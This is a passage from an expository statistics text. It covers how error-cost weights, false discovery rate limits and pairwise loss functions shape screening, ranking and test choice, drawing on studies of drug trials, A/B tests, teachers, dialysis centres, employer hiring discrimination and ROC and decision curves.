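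Requiring a drug to pass two independent trials instead of one, each at the 2.5% level, cuts a useless drug's chance of passing from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,600. If each trial detects an effective drug 90% of the time, the requirement also raises the chance of rejecting an effective drug from 10% to 19%.

If half of 1,000 drugs work, and we ignore the confirmatory evidence, dropping the second trial approves about 12 more useless drugs and 45 more effective ones, which is worthwhile if ω is below 3.7. If only a tenth of them work, it approves about 22 more useless drugs and nine more effective ones, so ω must be below 0.41. By Montazerhodjat and Lo's estimates of ω, one trial is the better choice for pancreatic cancer at both base rates, but for prostate cancer only at the higher one.

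## When unequal weights change the order of candidates

In the 1,000-candidate example, raising ω from 1/9 to 9 cut the list from 227 candidates to 12, and those 12 were also at the top of the longer list. Changing ω never changes the order when every candidate carries the same stakes, but it can when some candidates are worth more than others or some scores are more precise than others.

### Why equal stakes keep the order fixed

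From the break-even calculation, selecting a candidate who is good with probability p, instead of passing it over, lowers the expected cost by

p − (1 − p)ω = (1 + ω)p − ω

This is the candidate's net benefit. For two candidates with probabilities p and q, the net benefits differ by (1 + ω)(p − q). If p is larger than q, the difference is positive for every ω, so replacing the less likely candidate with the more likely one always lowers the expected cost. The best list of any length therefore contains the candidates with the highest probabilities. The weight ω affects only how far down the list the net benefit stays positive.

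Plotted against ω, a candidate's net benefit is a line that starts at p when ω is zero and falls by 1 − p for each unit of ω. A candidate with a smaller p starts lower and falls faster, so its net benefit is lower at every ω.

A funder with twenty equal grants and equal stakes can therefore award them without knowing ω, unless some proposals are so weak that it might be better to leave some grants unawarded.

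### When some candidates are worth more

Suppose candidate A has a 90% chance of being good and is worth 1 if it is. Candidate B has a 50% chance but is worth 4. A bad pick loses ω in either case. The net benefits are 0.9 − 0.1ω for A and 2 − 0.5ω for B. B's net benefit starts higher but falls faster as ω grows, so B ranks first when ω is below 2.75 and A ranks first when it is above.

| ω | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B | Choice with one place | Choice with unlimited places |
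|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | B | Both |
| 2.75 | 0.625 | 0.625 | Tie | Both |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | A | Both |
| 5 | 0.4 | −0.5 | A | A |
| 10 | −0.1 | −3 | Neither | Neither |

A screener with one place to fill has to compare the sizes of A's and B's net benefits, but one with unlimited places can select every candidate whose net benefit is positive. B's is positive until ω reaches 4 and A's until ω reaches 9, so B drops out first as ω rises, even though B is the better choice for a single place when ω is low. A funder who can only narrow ω to between 1 and 5 cannot choose between them for a single grant. With two grants, the same funder would certainly back A and be unsure only about B.

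More generally, suppose a candidate is worth g if good and costs cω if bad. The right order depends on the task:

| Task | Order candidates by | Can a stricter standard change the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Select everyone worth selecting | pg / [(1 − p)c] | No |
| Fill a fixed number of places | pg − (1 − p)cω | Yes |
| Gain as much as possible within an FDR limit of α | pg / [(1 − p − α)c] | Yes |

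### Weights under a false discovery limit

The formula for an FDR limit comes from *Weighted False Discovery Rate Control in Large-Scale Multiple Testing* (Basu, Cai and colleagues, 2018). Their weighted FDR is the expected total weight c of the bad candidates selected, divided by the expected total weight of everyone selected. They compare the problem to packing a knapsack. A candidate whose local false discovery rate is below α makes room, because it pulls the average down, and a candidate above α uses room up. The screener selects all the candidates that make room, then adds the others in order of expected gain per unit of room used, the ratio given by the formula in the table.

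The order of candidates depends on the limit α, because α affects how much room each candidate uses. In one of Basu and colleagues' examples, candidate C has an 11.2% chance of being bad and a gain of 83.32 if good, while D has a 5.5% chance of being bad and a gain of 11.95 if good. Both have a weight c of 1. With a 1% limit, C gains 725 per unit of room and D gains 251, so C comes first. With a 5% limit, C gains 1,194 and D gains 2,259, so D comes first. D gains more per unit at this limit because its chance of being bad is barely above 5%, so it uses almost no room. The order changes at a limit of about 4.5%.

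No such swap occurs when the screener assigns a cost to each error and has unlimited places. C is then worth selecting until ω reaches about 660, and D until about 205. The FDR limit in effect gives a candidate extra credit for keeping the average down, and gives the same credit for minor and major discoveries. That is a reason to prefer a cost ratio once someone has valued each candidate separately.

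Basu and colleagues tried their method on genetic data from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed families in Massachusetts since 1948. They looked for variants associated with body mass index among 578 people in the study's second generation, and gave more weight to variants that had shown an association among 399 people in the first. The table shows how many variants they selected with a 10% FDR limit.

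| Association in the first generation | Variants tested | Equal weights | Weights of 4, 2 and 1 | Weights of 10, 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (p-value below 0.001) | 1,043 | 3 | 5 | 53 |
| Moderate (0.001 to 0.01) | 5,277 | 23 | 33 | 57 |
| Weak or none | 220,392 | 2,019 | 1,997 | 1,663 |
| Total | 226,712 | 2,045 | 2,035 | 1,773 |

With the heaviest weights, a variant from the strong group could be selected with a p-value as high as 0.032, while one from the weak group needed a p-value of about 0.002 or less. The weights mattered far less under a 5% limit, where the heaviest raised the number selected from the strong group only from 1 to 4. Nobody knows which of these associations are real, so we can't judge from the counts whether the weighted list is better.

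Researchers can also use weights to promote their favourite candidates. Basu and colleagues advise choosing the weights before seeing the main data, avoiding extreme values and checking how much the results depend on them. For genetic studies, they recommend weighting only the gains and leaving the FDR unweighted, so that the weights cannot loosen the limit on false discoveries.

### Ranking by the size of the gain

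Sometimes the gains can be estimated from the data. In *Ranking by Lifts*, Basu and Berman (2024) consider companies that run many A/B tests, in which some visitors see the existing web page and others see a new version. The lift is the proportional increase in the share of visitors who click or buy. Switching to the new version costs money, and the amount can vary by test. Basu and Berman rank the tests by the expected extra profit from switching, divided by how much of the FDR limit the switch uses up. A test with a large estimated lift therefore moves up the list even if the evidence for it is a little weaker.

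One simulation used sets of 2,000 tests in which 80% of the new versions made no difference and the rest raised or lowered the response rate by one percentage point. In one setting, with a 5% limit, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found 30% of the good candidates and captured 39% of the possible profit. Ranking by lift found 26% of the good candidates but captured 46% of the profit. After subtracting switching costs, ranking by lift earned about 12% more than Benjamini–Hochberg. A screener who compared the methods by how many good candidates they missed would have preferred the less profitable one.

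Basu and Berman also analysed 2,766 real experiments that more than 1,000 companies ran on Optimizely, a testing platform. With a 5% limit and equal profits, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selected 142 new versions with an average estimated lift of 67%, while their method, which ranks by lifts, selected 133 with an average of 73%. This comparison favours their method, because selecting partly on estimated lifts tends to pick versions whose estimates are too high. They acknowledge that the true lifts are unknown.

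A company that knows its profits and switching costs in money doesn't need the FDR limit, because it can switch whenever the expected extra profit exceeds the cost. The limit is more useful to a company that knows only the relative costs of different switches.

### Selecting for total value

When the number of places is fixed and losses count the same as gains, the screener should take the candidates with the highest expected values. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (Coey and Hung, 2023) studies how much a screener loses by estimating the distribution of true quality from the data, compared with one who knows it.

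The loss shrinks quickly as the number of candidates grows. An error in the estimated distribution leads to mistakes only for candidates close to the cutoff. A smaller error leads to fewer mistakes, and each mistake loses less because the candidates who wrongly swap places are closer in value. The loss is roughly the number of mistakes times their size, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. If the distribution has a known general shape, a hundred times as many candidates makes the error about ten times smaller. The share of candidates wrongly selected or rejected then falls about tenfold, and the average loss per candidate falls about a hundredfold.

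Coey and Hung checked this with simulations based on 4,677 experiments in which the website Upworthy tested different headlines and images. The task was to pick the top 10%. The loss fell at the predicted rate, and the method did well with a modest number of experiments. But the benchmark is a screener who sees the same noisy scores, so the simulations don't measure the value lost to the noise itself, which can be much larger.

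### When some scores are more precise

Coey and Hung note that their problem would be trivial if every score were equally precise, because the highest scores would then have the highest expected values. In practice, precision varies because some experiments have more visitors than others, and some teachers have taught more pupils. To examine how this affects rankings, Gu and Koenker compare ordering candidates by expected quality (the posterior mean) with ordering them by the probability of belonging to the true top group, such as the top 5%. With equal precision, a higher score raises both numbers, so the two orders are identical.

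When candidates are measured with unequal precision, unequal error weights can change their order. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One candidate scores 1.5 on a precise test, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Another scores 2.2 on a noisy test, whose error has a standard deviation of 1. The noisy score is less reliable, so the second candidate's expected quality is only 1.1, compared with 1.2 for the first. But the second candidate's true quality is more uncertain, so it is more likely to be exceptional.

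| What counts as good | Chance that the precisely measured candidate is good | Chance that the noisily measured candidate is good |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 16% | 22% |
| Top 10% | 43% | 40% |
| Top 25% | 88% | 73% |

Changing ω still cannot change the order if the definition of "good" is fixed and all mistakes of the same kind have equal costs. Changing the definition can change the order, and in this example the two candidates swap places when the top group is about the top 8.5%.

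If costs depend on the size of a mistake, ω can change the order too. Suppose a candidate is worth selecting only if its quality is above 1, and the screener has one place. The noisily measured candidate has a larger expected gain above that line than the other candidate (0.33 vs. 0.30), but also a larger expected loss below it (0.23 vs. 0.10). It is the better choice if a unit of loss counts for less than about 0.28 of a unit of gain. A funder looking for rare breakthroughs might reasonably give losses that little weight.

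Ranking candidates by the wrong definition of "good" can miss many of the best ones. In an example from Gu and Koenker, 85% of candidates have a true quality of about −1, 10% have 0.5 and 5% have 5. Two screeners want to find the top 5%, with the same number of places and a 10% FDR limit. The first ranks candidates by their chance of being above zero and finds 39% of the top group. The second ranks them by their chance of being in the top 5% and finds 69%. The first screener does worse because that ranking favours candidates with precise, middling scores, who are almost certainly above zero but very unlikely to be in the top 5%.

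### Teachers and dialysis centres

Gu and Koenker also let the screener limit both the number of places and the FDR. The screener selects candidates from the most to the least likely to be in the top group and stops on reaching either limit. When the data are noisy, the screener usually reaches the FDR limit first, which leaves some places empty.

One simulation of selecting the worst teachers used a distribution of teacher quality estimated from Los Angeles test scores. When the screener knew that distribution and kept the false discovery rate at 5%, ranking teachers by their chance of being in the bottom 1% found 39% of the teachers in that group, and ranking by expected quality found 37%. For the bottom 5%, the figures were 55% and 52%. When the false discovery rate limit was 10%, the gap for the bottom 5% shrank to less than one percentage point.

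Ranking by p-value did far worse. With every place filled and no FDR limit, 63% of the teachers it selected as the bottom 1% did not belong there, compared with 30% for raw scores and 28% for a standard estimate of expected quality. A p-value measures how strong the evidence is that a teacher is below average, so a slightly weak teacher with many pupils can have a smaller p-value than a very weak teacher with few.

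The choice of ranking method mattered much less in Gu and Koenker's study of 3,230 US kidney dialysis centres, which compared the number of patients who died in 2004–2006 with the number expected given the patients' health. The official rating system gives its top grade to 22% of centres. They estimate that about 43% of the centres chosen by raw scores would not belong in the true top 22%, the same share as for centres chosen by a standard estimate of expected quality. Limiting the FDR to 20% cut the top-grade list from 711 centres to 230. Performance also seemed to change a good deal over time, since only 44% of the centres in the top grade in one three-year period were still there in the next.

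For these centres, the number selected made a far bigger difference than the order. Patients choosing among the 230 would be much less likely to pick a centre that did not deserve its grade, but about 480 other centres would lose the grade, including many that deserved it. Whether that is an improvement depends on ω.

### The dispute over what to guarantee

Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2022) argue in *Comment on "Invidious Comparisons"* that an FDR limit is too weak a guarantee when the stakes are high. They would instead limit the chance of making even one false selection. A school district could then defend its dismissals by saying that "with high probability, no teachers were fired incorrectly". An FDR limit doesn't justify that claim, because it controls only the average share of selections that are false. Even with an FDR of 5%, the chance that more than half of the dismissals were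 mistakes could be as high as 10%.

Mogstad and colleagues also object to averaging over teachers' possible qualities. Gu and Koenker treat each teacher's quality as a random draw from a common distribution, and their FDR is an average over such draws as well as over measurement error. Mogstad and colleagues want a guarantee that holds whatever the true qualities are, because they think teachers will see their own quality as fixed and find that average irrelevant.

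To show the difference, they imagine a family that wants to move to one of the ten areas with the highest income mobility among the 100 most populous US commuting zones. Their method selects five: San Francisco, Salt Lake City, Honolulu, Boston and Minneapolis. It selects the same five whether the permitted chance of any mistake is 5%, 10% or 20%. Gu and Koenker's method selects 11 areas with a 5% FDR limit and 14 with a 20% limit.

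Part of this gap comes from different definitions of "good". If only the ten best areas count as good, at least one area in a list of 11 (9%) must be a false discovery. Gu and Koenker can select 11 under a 5% limit because they count an area as good if it is above the 90th percentile of the estimated distribution, and more than ten of these 100 areas may be above that percentile.

The stricter guarantee has to hold for every possible set of true qualities, even sets that the data make very unlikely, so it gives up the information that each candidate's score provides about the others. It also treats one wrongful dismissal as just as bad as fifty and gives no weight to misses. Coey and Hung point out that a school district should also care about the pupils, for whom the total quality of the remaining teachers matters more than the number of mistakes.

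In the published version of their paper, Gu and Koenker describe their approach as complementary to earlier work by Mogstad and colleagues on confidence in rankings. That seems right, since the two methods suit different losses. A family can move to only one place, so it loses little if a short list omits several other good ones. A housing agency that sends thousands of families to the listed areas could lose much more, because the five areas may not have room for them all.

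## Ranking with a penalty for wrong orderings

A published ranking has to serve readers as different as the family and the housing agency, so it makes sense to judge it pair by pair. Kline and colleagues worked out how to build such a ranking when a wrong ordering does more harm than a right one does good. Some figures in their report card on US employers changed between the 2023 draft and the final version, published in 2024.

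### A bet on each pair

Suppose the publisher thinks candidate A ranks above candidate B with probability p. Kline and colleagues treat the choice of what to publish as a bet. Putting the pair in the right order earns λ, putting it in the wrong order loses 1, and declaring a tie earns nothing. Placing A above B therefore has an expected payoff of

λp − (1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − 1

which is positive when p is above 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the publisher orders every pair by whichever candidate is more likely to be ahead. With λ = 0.25, the publisher needs 80% confidence and declares a tie when p is between 20% and 80%. With λ = 0, everyone ties.

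This is the break-even rule again, with λ in place of 1/ω. If λ is 0.25, a wrong ordering is penalized four times as heavily as a missed one, so the break-even probability is 4/(1 + 4), or 80%. The errors here concern the order of two candidates, not whether either one is good or bad. A false positive is a wrong ordering, and a missed opportunity is a tie between two candidates whom the publisher could have put in the right order.

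Kline and colleagues also offer a way to think about where λ might come from. Imagine readers who each choose between A and B and gain 1 if they pick the better one. A share q of them already know which is better, but everyone follows the published order if there is one. If the publisher declares a tie, the informed readers choose correctly and the rest guess, so on average (1 + q)/2 of the readers get it right. If the publisher orders the pair, all of them are right with probability p. Ordering is better when p is above (1 + q)/2, which is the same rule as before with

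λ = (1 − q)/(1 + q)

A λ of 0.25 then fits an audience in which 60% already know the answer. If nobody knows it, λ is 1, because even weak evidence is better than a guess.

This interpretation assumes that informed readers trust the ranking over their own knowledge. If they ignored the ranking, a wrong ordering would mislead only people who would otherwise have guessed, and the publisher should order every pair. The interpretation also leaves out harm to the candidates being ranked. A report card that wrongly names an employer as a heavy discriminator may harm that employer more than it harms any reader.

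### From pairs to a whole ranking

Across all pairs, the loss is

(share of pairs in the wrong order) − λ × (share of pairs in the right order)

Kendall's τ, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The loss can therefore also be written as

(1 − λ) × (share of pairs in the wrong order) − λτ

The publisher doesn't know the true order, so both quantities must be expected values calculated from the pairwise probabilities. The discordance rate is the expected share of pairs in the wrong order. When λ is 1, the separate penalty on this rate disappears and the publisher maximizes the expected τ.

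The difficulty is that a ranking has to be consistent. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C, and if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A must tie with C. Bets placed on each pair separately can break these rules, so the publisher has to settle all the pairs together. For each pair, let d(i,j) be 1 if i is above j and 0 otherwise, and let e(i,j) be 1 if they tie. Exactly one of d(i,j), d(j,i) and e(i,j) must equal 1, and every set of three candidates must satisfy

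d(i,j) + d(j,k) ≤ 1 + d(i,k)

d(i,k) + (1 − d(j,k)) ≤ 1 + d(i,j)

e(i,j) + e(j,k) ≤ 1 + e(i,k)

The middle line means that if i is above k and j is not above k, then i must be above j. The expected loss is a weighted sum of these zeros and ones, so this is an integer linear program, which standard software can solve. The 97 employers form 147,440 sets of three.

Voting theorists have studied the same problem. If p is the share of voters who prefer A to B, the ranking for λ = 1 is the one produced by the election method that the Marquis de Condorcet proposed in 1785. Kline and colleagues prove that a version of Condorcet's best-known principle still holds when λ is smaller. They show that a candidate who beats each of the others with a probability above 1/(1 + λ) always takes first place alone.

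The ranking expected to get the most pairs right can differ from the one most likely to be entirely correct. In one of their examples, the order C-A-B has a 37% chance of being the true one, B-A-C has a 30% chance, and A-B-C, A-C-B and B-C-A have 11% each. A then ranks above B with a probability of 59%, and A and B each rank above C with a probability of 52%. The best ranking by pairs is A-B-C, which has 1.37 expected wrong pairs, compared with 1.45 for C-A-B, but only an 11% chance of being entirely correct. A loss that counts wrong pairs suits readers who will compare two candidates at a time, but would not suit a bettor who has to name the exact finishing order of a race.

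### Three candidates who cannot be ranked pair by pair

Suppose the publisher's beliefs about the true values of A, B and C are independent normal distributions with means of 2, 1.1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between any two true values then has a standard deviation of √2, so the probability that A is above B is Φ(0.9/√2), or 74%. The probability is 78% that B is above C and 92% that A is above C.

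With λ = 0.25, only the 92% pair exceeds the 80% threshold. Deciding each pair separately would therefore put A above C but tie B with both, which is impossible in a ranking. The table compares the consistent rankings that keep the most likely order.

| Ranking | Expected pairs in the wrong order | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| All three tied | 0 | 0 |
| A, then B, then C | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| A, then B and C tied | 0.34 | 0.07 |
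| A and B tied, then C | 0.30 | 0.13 |

The best choice is to tie A and B and rank both above C. Ranking B above C has a 78% chance of being correct and an expected loss of 0.02, but it keeps A above C, which has an expected gain of 0.15. So a pair in the published ranking can have less than an 80% chance of being in the correct order.

The need for consistency can also rule out an ordering that is probable enough on its own. If λ is 0.15, ordering a single pair requires a probability of 87%, and A against C still qualifies. But putting A above C forces the publisher to separate B from at least one of them, and even the better of those two options has an expected loss larger than the expected gain from ordering A and C. The best ranking therefore ties all three. In this example, the publisher should use one grade when λ is below about 0.17, two grades between 0.17 and 0.36, and three above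 that.

A small change in a middling candidate's mean can change its grade. B shares the top grade when its mean is 1.1, but it would share the bottom grade with C if its mean were 0.9.

### Ranking names

Kline and colleagues applied the method to their hiring experiment, which ran from October 2019 to April 2021. They sampled up to 125 entry-level vacancies per company, each in a different US county, and tried to send each vacancy four pairs of applications. One application in each pair had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. The outcome was whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

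As a trial run, they ranked the 76 first names in the experiment by how often employers responded. Nineteen names came from each combination of race and sex.

| λ | Probability needed for a single pair | Grades | Expected rank correlation (τ) | Discordance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | Above 85% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 2 | 0.29 | 7% |
| 0.41 | 71% | 3 | 0.32 | about 8.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 76 | 0.44 | 28% |

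The two grades at λ = 0.25 largely separate the names by race, although the ranking procedure used no information about race. Distinctively white names make up 35 of the 53 names in the better grade, and distinctively Black names make up 20 of the 23 in the worse grade. The grades are only weakly related to whether a name is male or female, which fits the small average difference between the sexes in this experiment.

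Moving from λ = 0.25 to λ = 1 raises the rank correlation by half but quadruples the discordance rate. Most of the extra orderings are between names that employers probably treat almost identically.

The discordance rate is easy to misread because it counts tied pairs in the denominator. A ranking with two grades, one of 53 names and one of 23, orders 1,219 of the 2,850 pairs. A discordance rate of 7% means that about 200 of those 1,219 pairs are wrong, so two names picked from different grades have about a 16% chance of being in the wrong order.

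### Ranking employers

For employers, Kline and colleagues measured the contact gap, which is the log of the contact rate for white names minus the log of the rate for Black names. A gap of 0.10 means that white applicants heard back roughly 10% more often. They dropped 11 of the 108 companies for having too few contacts or vacancies. Among the remaining 97, the average gap and the typical standard error were both about 0.10, so for many firms the noise was as large as the gap itself.

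They used empirical Bayes to calculate every pairwise probability. Firms with noisier estimates also tended to have larger gaps, so they let the typical gap rise with the standard error. A common shrinkage formula that ignores this relationship pulls the noisiest estimates furthest towards the average, and it ranked these firms even less reliably than the raw estimates did.

Setting λ to 0.25 produces three grades. AutoNation and Genuine Parts, which owns Napa Auto, receive the worst grade, 81 firms receive the middle one, and 14 receive the best. The estimated gap averages 24% in the worst grade and 3% in the best. AutoNation had the largest raw gap, 0.43, but its standard error was 0.13. Genuine Parts had a raw gap of 0.33 with a standard error of only 0.07, and it ranks worst when λ is 1. Kline and colleagues caution that none of this is a legal finding against any company.

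They then added each firm's industry, because firms in the same industry tended to have similar gaps. In this version, a firm's expected gap depends partly on the gaps at other firms in its industry. The table compares the two rankings, both with λ = 0.25. The shares of pairs ordered, and of those in the wrong order, follow from the sizes of the grades.

| | Without industry | With industry |
|---|---|---|
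| Firms in each grade, worst to best | 2, 81, 14 | 9, 17, 60, 11 |
| Pairs the ranking puts in order | 28% | 57% |
| Discordance rate | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| Wrong orderings among ordered pairs | 14% | 10% |
| Expected rank correlation (τ) | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Variation in gaps that the grades explain | 25% | 70% |

Including industry makes each ordering in the ranking more likely to be right. The discordance rate still rises, because the ranking orders twice as many pairs as it does without industry.

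A low discordance rate can be misleading when a ranking orders few pairs. Without industry information, the ranking by sex has a discordance rate of only 1.8% because 89 of the 97 firms share one grade. About 11% of the pairs it does order are probably wrong.

All these rates are somewhat optimistic. The procedure chooses the grades that look best under the estimated probabilities, so errors in those probabilities make the result look better than it is. Kline and colleagues measured this bias with 250 simulated experiments. If the average bias in the simulations applies to the real data, the discordance rate is about 6.7% instead of 5.6% with industry, and about 5.7% instead of 3.9% without it.

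### The weight compared with the model

Without industry information, a publisher could also reach a rank correlation of 0.46 by raising λ to 1, but the discordance rate would be 27%. Adding industry information at λ = 0.25 gives the same correlation with a discordance rate of only 5.6%. Raising λ makes grades more informative but less reliable, while better information allows more reliable grades that are just as informative.

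That comparison assumes each model's probabilities are correct, and the choice of model can affect a firm's grade more than the firm's own results do. Disney contacted Black applicants slightly more often than white ones, with an estimated gap of −0.12, but the standard error was 0.24. The model without industry puts Disney in the middle grade. The model with industry gives it the worst grade, because most of its jobs in the sample were in shops and other firms in its retail category had large gaps. Adding industry moves Costco the other way, from third worst to 22nd. Kline and colleagues acknowledge that relying on industry should make grades more accurate on average but may make them less accurate for firms that are unlike others in their industry.

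The grades also depend on how industries are classified. Kline and colleagues used older industry codes in their 2023 draft, and only five firms received the worst grade with industry included. They updated the codes for the final version, which changed the industry classification of 19 firms, and the number of firms with the worst grade rose to nine.

Small changes in λ can also have a large effect on which firms get the worst grade. The figures below come from charts by Kline and colleagues that show every firm's grade for values of λ up to 0.5.

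| λ | Grades, without industry | Firms in the worst grade | Grades, with industry | Firms in the worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.29 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.31 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Without industry information, a change of 0.01 in λ can increase the number of firms with the worst grade from two to 14, and another 0.01 cuts it to one. Nobody can claim to know λ that precisely. Part of the jump is only a change of labels, because at 0.31 Genuine Parts alone has the worst grade and the other 13 firms share the second-worst grade with two more. But a newspaper that reports only the worst grade would name very different numbers of companies depending on λ.

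The loss function does not determine which of these lists to print. Each possible set of grades has an expected payoff that changes smoothly with λ, so at the value of λ where the best set switches, the old and new sets have equal payoffs. A publisher whose λ is near such a value should probably show readers more than one set of grades. Kline and colleagues' report card partly does this by listing, alongside the grades, the firms in their order for λ = 1, with an estimated gap and a range of uncertainty for each.

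Changing λ can reverse the order of two firms, because a cautious publisher gives more weight to precision. In the ranking by sex without industry information, State Farm appears to favour women more strongly than the clothing company VFC when λ is 1. When λ is 0.25, VFC is in the grade for firms that favour women, while State Farm is in the middle grade. State Farm's estimated gap is larger, but it is so uncertain that the firm might favour men.

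Cutting a list into equal parts does not avoid these problems. Kline and colleagues divided the firms into quarters or tenths by estimated gap, which lowered the discordance rate somewhat but lost too much rank correlation. Equal groups have boundaries at fixed places in the list, whether or not the evidence can separate the firms on either side.

### Charging more for larger mistakes

Under the loss so far, swapping two nearly identical firms is as bad as swapping the fairest and the most biased. To change this, Kline and colleagues multiply the gain or loss from each pair by a power of the true difference between the two firms, such as the square.

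In the three-candidate example, this leads the publisher to give A, B and C separate grades even though λ is still 0.25. A and B have a 26% chance of being in the wrong order. But if B really is above A, it is probably only slightly above, so that possibility accounts for 11% of the expected squared difference between them. The share for B and C is about 8%. Both are below the 20% the publisher will accept.

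Squaring the differences also produced more grades with the real data. In their 2023 draft, Kline and colleagues found five grades instead of two for the names. For employers, they found six instead of three without industry information and eight instead of four with it.

The extra grades do not reflect better evidence. With squared differences, λ compares units of squared error instead of numbers of pairs, so 0.25 no longer represents the same degree of caution. Squaring also gives far more weight to correctly ordering two very different firms than two similar ones. That suits a job seeker who loses little by choosing the slightly worse of two similar employers. It is less suitable when ranking a firm below a close competitor has consequences even if the true difference between them is small.

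### Grades and absolute standards

A relative grade does not measure how much any firm discriminates. If every firm's gap and its estimate rose by ten percentage points, the pairwise probabilities and the grades would stay the same. The method does not ensure that firms with the worst grade discriminate severely or that firms with the best grade do not discriminate. In their report card, Kline and colleagues therefore repeat a warning from Kline (2023), *A Comment on "Invidious Comparisons"*, against focusing on rankings without also considering absolute standards of conduct.

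US employment regulators have an absolute standard of this kind, the four-fifths rule. They generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The grades do not always match this rule. With industry included, O'Reilly Automotive and VFC both receive the worst grade for racial gaps, but their estimated contact rates for Black applicants are about 81% and 83% of the rates for white applicants, both above the 80% threshold.

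Gu and Koenker (2022) wrote in *Reply*, before the report card appeared, that ranking is "inherently relative" and that a legal system's search for absolute standards will often seem "quixotic". They thought it more realistic to make people aware of how uncertain rankings are. But a regulator deciding whom to investigate can avoid ranking by calculating the probability that each firm's gap exceeds a legal limit and applying the break-even rule to that probability. Kline and colleagues suggest that agencies could use their results to target investigations, and for that purpose the posterior distribution of each firm's gap is more useful than its grade.

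A publisher who thinks even a few wrong orderings are unacceptable could instead use Mogstad and colleagues' method, which limits the chance of making any. Gu and Koenker accept that such a strict rule may be preferable when the stakes are high, as in evaluating teachers. But when the data are noisy, the method may not produce any ranking. When Gu and Koenker applied it to estimates of how growing up in each of the 100 most populous US counties affects children's later incomes, the range of possible ranks for every county ran from 1 to 100, which amounts to giving them all the same grade.

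## Comparing screening tests when the weight is uncertain

A hospital choosing between two cancer tests also has a ranking problem, in which the tests are the candidates. Suppose each test gives a yes-or-no result, and 100 of every 1,000 people tested have cancer. Test A finds 90 of them and raises 180 false alarms, while Test B finds 70 and raises 45. Neither test is better on both counts, so the choice depends on the weight ω.

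Test A raises 180 false alarms and misses 10 ill people, for a total cost of 180ω + 10. Test B raises 45 false alarms and misses 30 ill people, for a total cost of 45ω + 30. The costs are equal when 135ω = 20, so ω = 1/6.75. A finds 20 more ill people than B but raises 135 more false alarms, or 6.75 for each extra person found. A is better only if a miss is more than 6.75 times as bad as a false alarm, which means a break-even probability below 12.9% (1/7.75).

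The hospital can often choose without knowing ω exactly. If its doctors agree that a miss is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm, they should pick A, whether the right figure is ten or fifty.

### The ROC curve

Most tests produce a score, so the hospital also has to choose a cutoff. For every possible cutoff, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of good candidates selected, s, against the share of bad candidates selected, f. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the cutoff is so strict that nobody is selected, to the top right, where everybody is. A worthless test follows the diagonal between these two points, and a good test bends towards the top left corner. Tests A and B have only one point each, at f = 20% and s = 90% for A and f = 5% and s = 70% for B.

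The cost ratio and the base rate together fix a slope on this graph. Suppose the screener lowers the cutoff slightly, which adds Δs to the share of good candidates selected and Δf to the share of bad ones. With a base rate of b, this saves b·Δs in misses and costs ω(1 − b)·Δf in false positives. The change is worthwhile if

Δs/Δf > ω(1 − b)/b

The best cutoff is therefore where the slope of the curve equals ω(1 − b)/b. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (de Paula, Mouriño and Domingues, 2026) explains that the slope at any cutoff is the height of the good candidates' score distribution there divided by the height of the bad candidates' distribution. The same rule gave the cutoffs in the 1,000-candidate example.

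The line from B to A on the graph has a slope of 20/15, or 1.33. With a base rate of 10%, A is better when 9ω is below this slope, which gives the same switch point of ω = 1/6.75. If only 1% of the people tested are ill, 99ω replaces 9ω, and A is better only if a miss is more than 74 times as bad as a false alarm. A test that suits a clinic for people with symptoms may therefore be the wrong one for the general population, even if everyone agrees on how to weigh the two errors.

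Some tests are never the best choice. Suppose test C finds 78 ill people and raises 120 false alarms. Neither A nor B beats it on both counts. But a hospital that gave A to a random five-ninths of its patients and B to the rest would find 81 ill people with the same 120 false alarms. So whatever ω is, at least one of A and B has a lower weighted error total than C.

Many medical studies avoid weighing costs by using the Youden index, which picks the cutoff where s − f is largest. The slope there is 1, so this cutoff is right only if ω equals b/(1 − b). For the Dutch mammograms, that would make a missed cancer 128 times as bad as a needless recall. Someone might defend that number, but doctors who use the Youden index have not chosen it. De Paula and colleagues analyzed coronavirus antibody tests and estimated that a cutoff based on explicit costs and a base rate could reduce the expected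 cost by up to 63% compared with the Youden cutoff. They also warned against taking the base rate from the study itself, because researchers often recruit fixed numbers of ill and healthy people.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision Curve Analysis*, turned the comparison of tests into a graph that shows where each one is worth using. (This is Elena Elkin, not the Elkan who corrected the German loan table.) They start from the threshold probability, the chance of disease at which a patient would just opt for treatment. This is the break-even probability, so the odds at the threshold are ω. The net benefit of a test on n people is

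(true positives − ω × false positives) / n

A test's net benefit is the sum of the net benefits of all the candidates selected, divided by n. A decision curve plots this number against the threshold, alongside the same number for treating everyone and for treating nobody, two policies that need no test. Vickers and Elkin used decision curves to compare models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles, which a surgeon can remove at the same time as the prostate.

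The table gives the net benefit of tests A and B per 1,000 people. Following up nobody always scores zero.

| Threshold probability | ω | Follow up everyone | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1/49 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 69.1 |
| 5% | 1/19 | 52.6 | 80.5 | 67.6 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 0 | 70.0 | 65.0 |
| 12.9% | 1/6.75 | −33.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 1/4 | −125 | 45.0 | 58.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −800 | −90 | 25.0 |

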